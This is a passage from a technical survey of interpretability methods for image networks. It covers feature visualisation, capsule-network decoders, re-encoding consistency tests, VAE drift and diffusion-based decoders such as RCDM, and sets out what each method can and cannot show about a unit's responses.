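All this requires someone to tamper with the network. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered Inception-V1 processes photographs and searched images. They chose ten classes at random and made ten searched images for each class's unit in the last layer. In every layer, they then correlated the activity from each searched image with the activity from photographs of the same class. They scaled the correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

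The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a searched image for a cat unit was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Searched images and photographs thus activate the same class unit through largely different activity in the earlier layers.

To test whether any unusual image would give this result, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than searched images resembled ImageNet photographs.

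They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong, because participants in Borowski and colleagues' study used searched images from the same network to correctly predict its response to photographs 82% of the time. The test also compares activity position by position, so an image with the right features in unusual places would score low. It covers only one network, one search method and units in the last layer. But it does show that a searched image can activate a unit without activating the features through which photographs activate it.

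An image could pass the test and still misrepresent what activates a unit. Geirhos and colleagues note that if all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass while its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. The network would process that image much like a photograph, and a realistic decoded image could pass the test for the same reason.

### What the maximum reveals about other inputs

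Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's maximum response reveals little for certain about its responses to other images. They treat the unit as a function $f$ from images to activity and assume a perfect search, which returns an image with the highest possible activity, an image with the lowest, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A reader then uses these to predict how the unit will respond to other images.

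Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. According to the theorem, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit there is another with the same visualisation, and on at least one of the two the reader's worst error is half the range or more. The reader also can't reliably tell whether the response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

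An example with two pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, shows why. Let the two units be $f_1=x_2$ and $f_2=1-x_1$. For both, a search can return (0, 1) as the image with the highest activity, 1, and (1, 0) as the image with the lowest, 0. But on the all-white image (1, 1), the first unit's activity is 1 and the second's is 0.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can the visualisation guarantee useful predictions? |
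|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained neural network | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or always rises (or always falls) as pixels brighten | No |
| Its activity changes by at most a known amount for a given change in the image | Only if that amount is small |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes |

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees and doesn't establish how often training produces misleading units, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. People can still do better than chance on many real units, but they can't tell from the visualisation alone which units they are reading correctly. The same argument applies to a few top-activating photographs, since two units can share their five strongest images and respond differently to other images. In the two-pixel example, extra searches from different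 starting points would help, because some would find bright first pixels for $f_1$ but none would for $f_2$.

### When a searched image contradicts a decoded one

In the fooling circuit, the decoder is a better guide than the search to how unit $A$ behaves on photographs. A decoder trained on photographs and the unit's activity would learn to draw feathers when the unit is strongly active, which is correct for photographs. The search would produce a doughnut, although no photograph of a doughnut activates the unit unless the small classifier makes a mistake. Anyone who treated the searched image as the truth would therefore reject the decoder's more accurate description.

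The searched image is still evidence, because unit $A$ does respond to the synthetic doughnut, as the researcher can confirm by measuring its activity. One such image is enough to refute the claim that only feathers activate the unit. It doesn't show that the unit responds to doughnuts in general, or that its response to feathers isn't real. Likewise, Peer and colleagues' search result can't show that the decoded sneaker is a bad description of the real images that activate the sneaker capsule.

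### Training with a decoder changes the searched images

A search that does not use the decoder can still reflect its influence. *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* applied activation maximisation to the 2017 capsule network, trained on handwritten digits with and without the reconstruction loss, and to an ordinary convolutional network. The researchers produced 100 images per network for each of the digits 6 and 1.

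With a strong reconstruction loss, every image for the 6 capsule had the closed loop and curved tail of a 6. Without it, heavy noise covered any features. The convolutional network produced vague oblong shapes in the lower half of the image for a 6 and mostly vertical lines for a 1. Because the search for these images did not use the decoder, the extra clarity must come from the encoder, which suggests that training with a decoder changes what the capsules respond to.

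Reconstruction also spread the variance of the capsule vectors more evenly over their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. It had a larger effect on this spread than routing did. Classification error fell from 0.39% to 0.28% across five training runs of the network with routing.

The searched images are weaker evidence than these measurements, because the comparison rests on how pictures of two digits look. The noise in the images from the network without reconstruction might also mean that the search was harder there, not that the network's capsules respond to noise. The search also introduced assumptions, because every 100 steps it applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The filter deletes isolated bright pixels, which are what Peer and colleagues found in their ordinary capsule network. It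 was used for all the networks, so it can't explain the difference between those with and without reconstruction, but it may explain why this search found digits at all.

Comparison images for a decoded image therefore have to come from the same trained network, not from a copy trained without a decoder.

The same work also perturbs dimensions without a decoder, using a method called activation matching. The researchers changed a capsule's vector along its second principal component, then searched for an input whose own capsule vector matched the new values. The resulting images changed in scale, vertical position and thickness roughly as intended, but rotation affected only parts of a digit. Because the search uses the encoder, each image shows what input would produce the changed vector, which a decoded image doesn't. The match may be poor if no input produces that vector, so each image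 should appear with its remaining distance from the target.

### Searching through a generator

Unrestricted searches often end in noise, so researchers restrict them to natural-looking images. Nguyen and colleagues did this by searching through a generator, a network that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to turn the activity of a layer in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, back into realistic photographs. In other words, the generator is a decoder. The search starts from a code $y$, draws the image $G(y)$, feeds it to the network under study and changes the code to increase the activity of the chosen unit $h$:

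$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\big(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|\big)$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the unit's activity and $\lambda$ is 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs. The resulting images look far more realistic than those from earlier searches. Unlike decoding, the search measures the unit's response at every step. But it can find only images the generator can produce, so it would probably miss a pattern of isolated pixels.

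The generator prior also weakens one of the main arguments for searching. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a searched image for the lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers, which usually show them on grass, may draw grass even if grass has no effect on the unit.

For a linear unit with weights $w$, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma_x$ as the real images. The search then maximises

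$$w^\top x-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,x^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}x$$

and the solution is $x=\Sigma_x w/\lambda$. Apart from its overall strength, this is the decoded image. The table applies each method to the earlier unit $u=x_1-0.5x_2$, with images scaled so that the first pixel is 1.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Decoding | (1, 0.5) |
| Averaging strongly activating real images | (1, 0.5) |
| Searching under a prior that matches the real images | (1, 0.5) |
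| Searching with a limit on overall contrast only | (1, −0.5) |
| Brightening the second pixel of an image by 1 | Activity falls by 0.5 |

Only the contrast-limited search and the edit show that a bright second pixel suppresses the unit. So when a decoded image matches one found by searching through a generator, the match may come from correlations that the decoder and generator both learned from the same photographs.

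Nguyen and colleagues tested for this problem. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. The altered images had shuffled quarters for the first network, swapped colour channels for the second and blurring for the third. The researchers then used the same generator as before to search for images that activated the class units. The images found for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurring, while those for ordinary classes were usually coherent.

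This is good evidence that a unit can override the prior when it strongly prefers something unusual. It doesn't show what the generator adds when the unit has no preference, such as grass that the unit ignores. The generator's images were best for CaffeNet itself and tended to get worse for networks with less similar designs, so a poor image may reflect a mismatch between the generator and the network rather than the unit. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, although they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. Diffusion models produce even more convincing images, which makes it harder still to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's.

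### Matching the activity of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, likewise object that a generator makes it unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study. Their method uses no generator and adjusts a new image until its activity in several layers has a similar distribution to that of a set of reference images. The references are either random images of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. Matching this distribution, instead of maximising activity, discourages repeated patterns that would drive a unit higher than real images do.

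For hidden units, VITAL also weights the activity by its relevance to the chosen unit, found by tracing the unit's response back through the layers. If grass activates many channels but contributes little to a unit that detects beaks, the weighting should keep grass out of the image.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, a search that gives the image the frequency content of a typical photograph. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images and 29.4% of MACO's to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the class correctly for 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

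These results show that VITAL's images are recognisable, but not that they explain the unit. For units inside the network, participants rated how well each image matched the unit's top-activating patches, and VITAL builds its images to resemble the activity those patches produce. Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict a unit's response to new images, but this study did not. VITAL's image is best understood as a summary of the reference images, so it is likely to omit anything that activates the unit but is missing from those references.

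### Editing real images

A researcher can test a cause directly by changing one thing in a real image, feeding both versions to the encoder and comparing the unit's activity. For example, replacing grass with pavement tests whether grass matters to the lawn mower unit. Readers don't have to guess the answer from a picture, which is useful because people did badly when Zimmermann and colleagues asked them to predict the effect of a covered patch.

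Edits can fail in several ways. Zimmermann and colleagues covered 90-by-90-pixel squares and acknowledge that using a fixed size and shape limits how precisely they can hide the relevant part of an image. The plain square can itself affect the unit, since few photographs contain one. If either of two parts is enough to activate the unit, covering one of them changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The result also applies only to the edited image, so researchers need to repeat the edit on many images.

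A computer can also search for the edits. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from ten photographs for each of 12 class units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One set of edits silenced the unit while changing the photograph as little as possible, and another changed the photograph substantially while keeping the unit's activity the same. The second set shows what the unit ignores, which a single decoded or maximally activating image cannot. However, a small edit that silences a unit may be a pattern people can't describe, in which case it reveals a weakness of the unit but doesn't explain what the unit normally responds to.

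### Which comparison to use

If the claim is about ordinary inputs, the decoded image should be shown beside real images that activate the unit. Several strong examples work better than one, and weak and moderate examples help the reader see where the unit stops responding. The human studies support showing real images more clearly than any other choice, at least for units in convolutional networks.

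Real images aren't enough to test the claim that nothing else activates the unit, and an unrestricted search is a better test. A single strongly activating image of something else refutes the claim. Finding none supports it only weakly, because the search may have got stuck. The pictures should be shown with the unit's activity on the searched image and on typical real images, so that readers can tell a strong response from a failed search.

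Only edits directly test claims about which part of an image matters. Searches through a generator and methods such as VITAL can suggest what to edit. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis. For example, Nguyen and colleagues first searched for videos that activate units in an action-recognition network. The frames of the resulting videos did not follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed.

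## Feeding the decoded image back into the network

A decoded image is itself a possible input. A researcher can feed it to the encoder and check whether the unit responds as it did to the original image. This is the re-encoding test:

1. Feed an image $x$ to the encoder and record the unit's activity, $u(x)$.
2. Decode the activity to get the image $\hat{x}$.
3. Feed $\hat{x}$ to the same encoder and record $u(\hat{x})$.
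4. Compare the two activities, and repeat with many images.

A simple score for one image is

$$d = \frac{u(\hat{x})-u(x)}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activity across real images. A score of 0 means that the decoded image activates the unit exactly as much as the original did, and a negative score means that it activates the unit less. Suppose a capsule has a length of 0.9 on one image in ten and 0.1 on the others, so that $\sigma_u$ is 0.24. If the length falls from 0.9 on the original to 0.6 on the decoded image, the score is −1.25.

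The researcher can summarise many images by taking the root-mean-square of their scores. Replacing every image with another real image chosen at random would give about 1.4, so a decoder should score much lower. A capsule's length does not measure properties such as slant, so the researcher should also measure the angle between the original and re-encoded vectors. If the researcher changed a dimension before decoding, the re-encoded vector should match the changed vector, not the original one.

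A score near 0 shows that the decoded image activates the unit. Peer and colleagues did not report this score for their decoded sneaker, although it would have taken one run of the encoder. That run would have measured the sneaker capsule's length on a clear picture of a sneaker, which is close to the measurement they most needed for their argument.

### Classifying decoded images

Published versions of the test mostly compare classes, which is less precise than comparing activity. In *Towards the characterization of representations learned via capsule-based network architectures*, Tawalbeh and Oramas changed each dimension of a class capsule in turn, decoded the result and had the same capsule network classify the decoded image. They did this for the 2017 network and for a network with EM routing, the clustering procedure used in matrix capsules. Accuracy stayed relatively high for the 2017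 network. For the EM network, it fell gradually as they set the dimensions closer to the top of the measured range.

High accuracy does not establish that the decoded images show what the dimensions encode, because the mask in the 2017 design already reveals the digit. A decoder that ignored all 16 values and drew the same average 7 every time would still score close to 100% on 7s. The fall in accuracy in the EM network is also hard to interpret, since the decoder may have drawn poor digits from unusual values, or the encoder may have failed to recognise unusual but well-drawn digits. The type of routing may not be responsible for the fall, because the measured range reached 1 in the EM network and only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the other.

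In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) used the class-level test to detect adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misclassify them. Their capsule network classified an image, decoded the longest class capsule and then classified the decoded image. If the two classes differed, they flagged the input. In one example, the network classified an altered 4 as a 3, but classified the image decoded from the capsule for 3 as a 4.

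This example doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that a masked decoder for 3 has learned to draw only 3s, because this decoder also received background capsules, whatever the class. In the version for photographs of house numbers, the chosen class capsule supplied 4 values and the background capsules supplied 60. The shape of the digit 4 could have reached the picture through the background capsules.

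The test also failed on many ordinary images. When Qin and colleagues trained the network without any reward for consistency, the network put the decoded image in a different class from the original for 33.46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that the test was unsuitable for a network trained this way because it would raise too many false alarms. Those alarms are useful to someone who wants to use the decoded images as explanations, because each one identifies a decoded image that the network classifies differently from the photograph it was supposed to explain.

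They then added a term to the training loss that penalises the network when the decoded image and the input receive different classes. This made the re-encoding test usable as a detector but harder to use as evidence about explanations. A network can learn to pass the test by producing better pictures, or by adding faint patterns that push the classifier towards the input's class without making the picture more faithful. A network trained on this test therefore needs to be judged by a different one.

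### Re-encoding each step of a traversal

Comparing whole vectors makes the test more informative for dimension perturbation. Suppose a researcher raises dimension 5 of a capsule from 0.1 to 0.3, decodes the result and names the dimension "rotation" because the digit turns. If the re-encoded vector has 0.3 in dimension 5 and is otherwise unchanged, the encoder and decoder use that dimension in the same way. If dimension 5 returns to 0.1 and several others change instead, the name describes the decoder's behaviour but not the encoder's.

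Repeating this for all 16 dimensions gives a 16 by 16 table. Each entry is the change in one re-encoded dimension divided by the change the researcher made to an original dimension. A perfectly consistent encoder and decoder would give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vectors that no image can produce also fail the test. For example, the encoder can never return a capsule vector of length 1.02.

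Measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest that many traversals would fail. When they changed single numbers in the 2017 capsule network, the decoded digits rotated or their strokes thickened. Their scores, described earlier, test the opposite direction by measuring how a change in the input spreads over a capsule's 16 numbers. The score ranges from 0, if all 16 vary equally, to ln 16 (about 2.8), if only one varies. The capsule network scored 0.0031 for rotation. Taken at face value, this means that rotating a digit changes all 16 numbers by nearly the same amount, so "rotation" would be a poor name for any one of them, even if changing that number rotates the decoded digit.

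How much a traversal changes the picture also depends on how the decoder was connected during training. In a convolutional network with a plain decoder, Gu and colleagues found that moving a unit by up to 0.2 hardly changed the pictures. Even when they widened the range to 8 in either direction, no single unit clearly affected what the picture showed. When they trained the decoder with a mask, single units did change the digits, and adding the squashing function strengthened the effect.

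The mask did much less for the network's performance. In a simplified capsule network without routing, accuracy on shifted, rotated and stretched digits was 93.5% without a decoder, 93.6% with a masked one and 95.1% with a plain one. On overlapping digits, a plain decoder helped the full network about as much as the masked one. Readable traversals are therefore neither necessary for a decoder to improve the network nor evidence that it has.

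### Repeated passes through a variational autoencoder

A small mismatch that is hard to see after one pass can become obvious after several. If each pass preserves 90% of a unit's activity, only about 35% remains after ten. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) repeatedly fed the output of an ordinary variational autoencoder, trained on coloured handwritten digits, back into the network. The images drifted away from the starting digit.

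They attribute the drift to the training loss, which constrains the encoder on images in the dataset but not directly on images that the decoder produces. Even a model with the lowest possible loss can therefore encode a decoded image as a different latent vector from the one that produced it. This can happen even when the decoder reconstructs the training set very well.

Principal component analysis is a linear model that shows what consistency looks like. It compresses an image to its positions along the few directions in which the data vary most, then rebuilds the image from those positions. The first pass discards everything outside those directions, so later passes have nothing left to remove and change nothing. In the two-pixel example, a model that keeps only $x_1+x_2$ turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), and every further pass returns (0.5, 0.5). A change between the original and the first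 decoded image may therefore be a harmless loss of detail, but continued change in later passes shows that the encoder and decoder are inconsistent.

The images may also drift if each pass draws a random latent vector instead of using the encoder's means, even when the encoder and decoder match perfectly. A test of consistency should therefore use the means.

To prevent drift, Cemgil and colleagues added a second pass to the training. The decoder draws an image from a latent vector $z$, the encoder turns that image into a new vector $z'$, and the loss includes the average of

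$$\frac{\|z'-\rho z\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.975, as in their main experiments, this is about 10 times the squared distance between $z'$ and $0.975z$. Another term keeps the encoder from shrinking its spread to zero. The second pass adjusts only the encoder. In their example, the images from the new model did not drift.

The training also made the latent vectors more stable. A simple classifier that predicted the digit from the latent vector was 97.3% accurate, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary model. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 5.8%. But the decoder got slightly worse. The squared error on test images rose by 0.2%, and a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rose from 12.4 to 15.5. Cemgil and colleagues suspect that the extra constraint on the encoder causes this,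 but they don't know whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

This method suits building a new model whose decoded images should reproduce the original activity when fed back into the encoder. It is less suitable for explaining an existing model, because it changes the encoder whose units need explaining. A researcher could instead freeze the encoder and train only the decoder to produce such images, but the decoder might then learn the faint patterns described above.

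### When the encoder causes the failure

A decoded image can fail the test even if it looks almost exactly like the input. Sinha and Dieng (2021) showed in *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders* that a variational autoencoder often gives very different latent vectors to a digit and to a slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled copy of it. The problem remained when they added such copies to the training data, but it shrank when they also penalised the difference between the two vectors. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier using the latent vectors was 32.6% accurate for the ordinary model, 40.1% with the extra copies and 44.7% with the penalty as well.

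Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, since a latent vector that encodes a digit's position should change when the digit moves. But it also means a decoder could fail the re-encoding test by drawing the right digit one pixel too far to the left. Blur could have a similar effect, because decoded images are often blurrier than any image the encoder was trained on.

A control can separate these explanations. The researcher shifts the original image by a pixel, or blurs it until it is about as soft as the decoded image, and calculates the same score. If the altered original scores as badly as the decoded image, the bad score is little evidence that the decoded image shows the wrong thing. If the altered original scores close to 0 and the decoded image does not, the decoder has probably left out or added something that affects the unit's activation.

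### Why misleading images can pass

The test has a more serious weakness. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, every image from an ideal squared-error decoder passes, however misleading it is. Such a decoder returns the average of all images that produce the activity $u$. If the unit's weights are $w$, its response to that average is

$$w^\top E[x \mid u] = E[w^\top x \mid u] = u$$

If a unit is linear, the average of many images that each give $u$ also gives $u$. This holds for any images, however their pixels are correlated, so the decoded image can fail to give $u$ only if the decoder is imperfect.

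In the earlier two-pixel example, the decoded images for $u=x_1$ and $u=x_1-0.8x_2$ are both misleading, yet both return exactly $u=1$.

This guarantee doesn't hold for non-linear units. The earlier unit $|x_1-x_2|$ responds to (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not to their average, so a decoder that blended the two images would fail the test. The test is therefore good at detecting averages that don't activate the unit, but it cannot detect pixels that correlate with the unit's activity without causing it.

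### Deleting and inserting parts

To find out which parts of a decoded image matter, the researcher has to change the image before feeding it back. In a deletion test, they replace part of the image with a neutral value and measure the unit's activation again. In an insertion test, they add something that was not in the decoded image. The table shows both tests on the two-pixel units, where zero represents mid-grey.

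| Unit | Decoded image | Response to the decoded image | Response with the second pixel deleted | Response with the second pixel brightened by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1-0.8x_2$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $x_1-0.5x_2$ | (1.33, 0.67) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

For the first unit, deleting the bright second pixel doesn't change the response, so the decoder drew that pixel only because it usually accompanies the first pixel. For the second unit, the second pixel is already neutral, so deleting it reveals nothing, but inserting it lowers the response by 0.8. For the third unit, deleting a pixel that the decoder drew raises the response, so that pixel suppresses the unit.

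Deletion is easier to test than insertion, because the picture shows what to remove but not what might be missing. On a 28-by-28-pixel digit, the researcher could test insertion by brightening each of the 784 pixels in turn. A gradient calculation covers all the pixels at once, estimating how much a very small change in each would affect the unit. The estimate is exact for a linear unit, where it recovers the weights, but in a deep network it describes only very small changes around one image. The researcher should therefore confirm the largest effects by making the edits.

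In larger images, parts of other objects are better candidates than single pixels, and the best parts often come from classes that the network confuses with the unit's own class. The choice of neutral value also matters. On MNIST, painting over a stroke in black leaves a plausible digit, but a grey square would add a new object. Repeating the edits on real images that activate the unit helps catch results that hold only for the decoder's blurry pictures.

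The same approach can test the explanation that Sabour and colleagues drew from the two decoded pictures of a 5 misread as a 3. A researcher could change the suspected stroke in the input to match the decoded 5, leave everything else alone and measure the lengths of both capsules. If the capsule for 3 becomes much shorter and the capsule for 5 is now the longer one, the stroke mattered. If neither length changes, the difference between the two pictures was not the reason for the error.

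### Perfect reconstruction with two codebooks

The encoder and decoder can also appear consistent while people at the two ends label the same activity differently. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, studied systems that assign each latent vector of a variational autoencoder one of a limited number of codes. Each system has two codebooks, one that assigns codes from statistics of the encoder and another that assigns them from what the decoder produces. Their agreement is the probability that both give a latent vector the same code.

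Hayashi proved that the usual measures of training quality cannot detect this agreement. The proof uses two models. With three codes, the latent space is a square divided into a three-by-three grid. A cell's row is its code in the encoder's codebook, and its column is its code in the decoder's. The decoder produces a different image for each cell, and the dataset contains three of these images.

In the first model, the three images occupy the diagonal cells (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the codes always agree and the agreement is 1. In the second, they occupy (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), so the codes never agree and the agreement is 0. Despite this difference, both encoders put every image in its own cell, and both decoders return it perfectly. The loss is the same for every image, each code is equally common, and the two models generate the same distribution of new images.

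The re-encoding test would not distinguish the models either, because re-encoding returns each decoded image to the cell it came from. The remedy is a table of how often each encoder code occurs with each decoder code. In this example, the table shows that the decoder's labels are out of order, and relabelling its codes fixes the mismatch.

Hayashi also measured agreement in five variational autoencoders trained on MNIST, with ten codes each. Agreement was 0.770 for latent vectors from real test images and 0.525 for random vectors drawn from the model's standard normal distribution. A label that fits a region when real digits are encoded may therefore fit less well when someone decodes random vectors from the same space.

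The theorem shows that perfect reconstruction is compatible with complete disagreement, but it does not show that training tends to produce such disagreement. Agreement depends heavily on how the codebooks are chosen. Across 240 trained models, switching between four ways of assigning codes changed the agreement within the same model by a median of 0.565. In the constructed example, each decoder returns exactly the image that went in, so the pictures themselves are correct. But if one researcher names a latent region after the real images that land in it and another names it after the images it decodes to, good reconstruction does not show that the two names mean the same thing.

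### Comparing the decoded image with the input

The distance check described earlier needs no second pass through the encoder. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed it in *DARCCC* as a way to detect adversarial images. An adversarial image usually doesn't look like a typical member of the class the network assigns to it, so the image decoded from that class's capsule tends to be far from the input.

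In the detection study described earlier, Qin and colleagues tested this check against four standard methods of altering MNIST digits. When any wrong class counted as a success, three of the methods produced almost no errors that escaped the check. The fourth made the capsule network misclassify every digit, and 19% of the altered digits went undetected, compared with 63% for a convolutional network with a plain decoder. Stronger attacks designed to evade the check later made it less useful.

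The check also detected ordinary distortions, and for these the type of decoder made a large difference. The table gives the results for MNIST digits with altered contrast.

| Network and decoder | Images misclassified | Images misclassified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, masked decoder | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional network, masked decoder | 72.0% | 32.6% |
| Convolutional network, plain decoder | 73.4% | 49.4% |

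The capsule network made the most errors, but the check detected all of them. Qin and colleagues also compared three capsule networks on CIFAR-10, and the check again worked worst when the decoder received all the capsules at once. A decoder that receives more of the activity can presumably reproduce an unusual input more closely, so the distance stays small and the check misses the error.

The check therefore detects unusual inputs because the decoder fails to reproduce them. For the same reason, the decoded image is a poor picture of what activated the capsule in those cases.

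Qin and colleagues also compared images decoded from different capsules. For unaltered MNIST digits, the image from the correct capsule was usually much closer to the input than images from the other nine. This partly answers the doubt about misread digits, where both decoded images resembled the input. A close match from a second capsule is unusual for correctly classified digits, so it may be informative about the error when a digit is misread. However, part of the difference between capsules comes from training, because the mask means that only the correct capsule learned to reproduce its input.

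The distance is harder to interpret on photographs. Two pictures of the same object can differ greatly in their pixels, which Qin and colleagues call a weakness of their method. They also consider it misguided, for datasets such as ImageNet, to make the decoder reconstruct the whole scene when a class capsule is supposed to describe one object. If the decoder reconstructs a dog correctly but not the sofa, the distance will be large even though the picture may describe the dog capsule well. If it reconstructs both correctly, either the capsule contains information about the sofa or the decoder has filled it in without that information. Deleting the sofa and measuring the capsule again would show whether the sofa affects the capsule's response, but not whether the capsule or the decoder supplied it.

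## Using a powerful image generator as the decoder

When the activity does not determine a detail, a small decoder draws a blur, so the viewer can at least see that something is missing. A powerful image generator draws a sharp, plausible detail instead. Researchers adopted generators anyway because a blur is often too vague to interpret, and an average of many images may resemble none of them.

The pixel in the earlier example was white in three of ten images and black in the rest, and a decoder trained on squared error makes it dark grey. A generator that draws random samples instead makes it white in about 30% of its images and black in the others, so each image is sharp and the whole set shows the range of possibilities.

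The sharp images have a larger pixel error. A sampled pixel differs from the true one 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which gives a mean squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.21 for the grey pixel. Even a perfect sampler has exactly twice the error of a decoder that outputs the average, so anyone comparing the two by pixel error alone would choose the blurred decoder.

### How RCDM works

Bordes and two colleagues built the best-known decoder of this kind to study self-supervised encoders. These encoders learn from unlabelled images, often by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. In Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, the decoder is a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. They call it a representation-conditioned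 diffusion model, or RCDM. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation $h$ of each training image $x$. In the main experiments, $h$ had 2,048 numbers and came from a ResNet-50, and the images came from ImageNet.
2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide it completely.
3. Give the diffusion model $g$ the noisy image and $h$, and train it to predict the noise by minimising $\|g(x+\epsilon,\,h)-\epsilon\|^2$.
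4. To decode a new image's representation, start from pure noise and remove the predicted noise step by step.
5. Repeat with the same $h$ and different starting noise to get several samples.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, so by the earlier result about averages, the best prediction at every step is the average of all training images that fit both the noisy image and $h$. At the start, every image that fits $h$ also fits the noisy image, so the prediction is the same blurred average that a small decoder would return. Each step then sets a little more detail, so fewer images fit, until only one sharp image, determined by the random noise, remains.

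Older methods lacked either realism or variety. Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder produced realistic images, but only one for each representation. A gradient search can find many images that match a representation, but they may not look natural.

Bordes and colleagues also tested their samples by feeding each one back into the encoder and ranking the images of the ImageNet validation set by how close their representations were to the sample's. For three of the four self-supervised encoders, the original image had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.01, so it was almost always the closest. The average was 1.16 for the fourth encoder and 5.65 for a network trained on labels. They attribute the last result to such a network giving similar representations to images of the same class, so that a small deviation is enough to change which image is closest.

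### What stays the same and what varies

Bordes and colleagues infer that the representation contains whatever stays the same across samples and omits whatever varies. If every sample shows a dog facing left but the background keeps changing, the representation contains the dog and its pose but not the background.

However, a detail can also stay the same because the generator nearly always draws it in that context. Suppose that a representation specifies only "boat", and that 95% of the boats in the generator's training set are on water (all numbers here are invented). A perfect sampler then draws water in 95% of its images. The chance that seven samples all show water is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so a viewer following the rule would usually conclude, wrongly, that the representation specifies water. The viewer would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one boat on land.

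Changing the input is much more efficient than drawing more samples. The table shows how often the samples would contain water for two photographs and two possible representations.

| Photograph given to the encoder | Representation specifies only "boat" | Representation also specifies the background |
|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | 95% | 100% |
| Boat on a trailer in a car park | 95% | 0% |

Seven samples showing water from the photograph at sea are only 1.4 times as likely if the representation specifies the background as if it doesn't. With the trailer photograph, a single sample showing water rules out a representation that specifies the background, assuming the decoder uses everything in the representation.

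Because of the null-space limit described earlier, the re-encoding test can't detect the invented water. If the encoder ignores the background, a boat at sea and a boat on a trailer have the same representation, so a sample with the wrong background passes the test. Another option is a null-signal control, which shows what the generator produces without any information about the input.

In defence of the rule, "boat" does carry some information about water. If 20% of the training photographs show water, learning that a photograph contains a boat raises the probability that it shows water from 20% to 95%. The samples correctly show what one could predict from the representation, but it would be wrong to conclude that the encoder distinguishes boats on water from boats on land, or that water affects its activity.

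### When a detail varies but the representation contains it

The other half of the rule can fail too, because a decoder may not use everything it receives. Bordes and colleagues tested RCDM on segmentation masks from Cityscapes, which are street scenes with each type of object painted in a flat colour. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reconstructed these masks poorly, but a second RCDM, trained on Cityscapes masks with the same frozen encoder, reproduced them almost exactly. The encoder's representation therefore contained the information, even though the encoder had never trained on such masks. Someone who saw only the first decoder's samples would have wrongly concluded that the encoder had discarded it.

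Sampling settings also affect how much the images vary. Many diffusion models use guidance, which makes images more realistic but less diverse. In the boat example, if guidance raised the share of images with water from 95% to 99%, the chance that seven samples all show water would rise from 70% to 93%. RCDM doesn't use the classifier-based form of guidance, which would require a classifier trained on noisy images.

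*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, a system with a diffusion decoder that generates images from the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Running the diffusion process backwards finds the starting noise that leads to a particular photograph. With that noise and no further randomness, the decoder reproduces the photograph, because the noise supplies whatever CLIP's representation lacks. Adding randomness to the later steps makes the details that CLIP discarded vary. A faithful image made with the recovered noise therefore reveals little about what the representation contains.

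### What RCDM showed about self-supervised encoders

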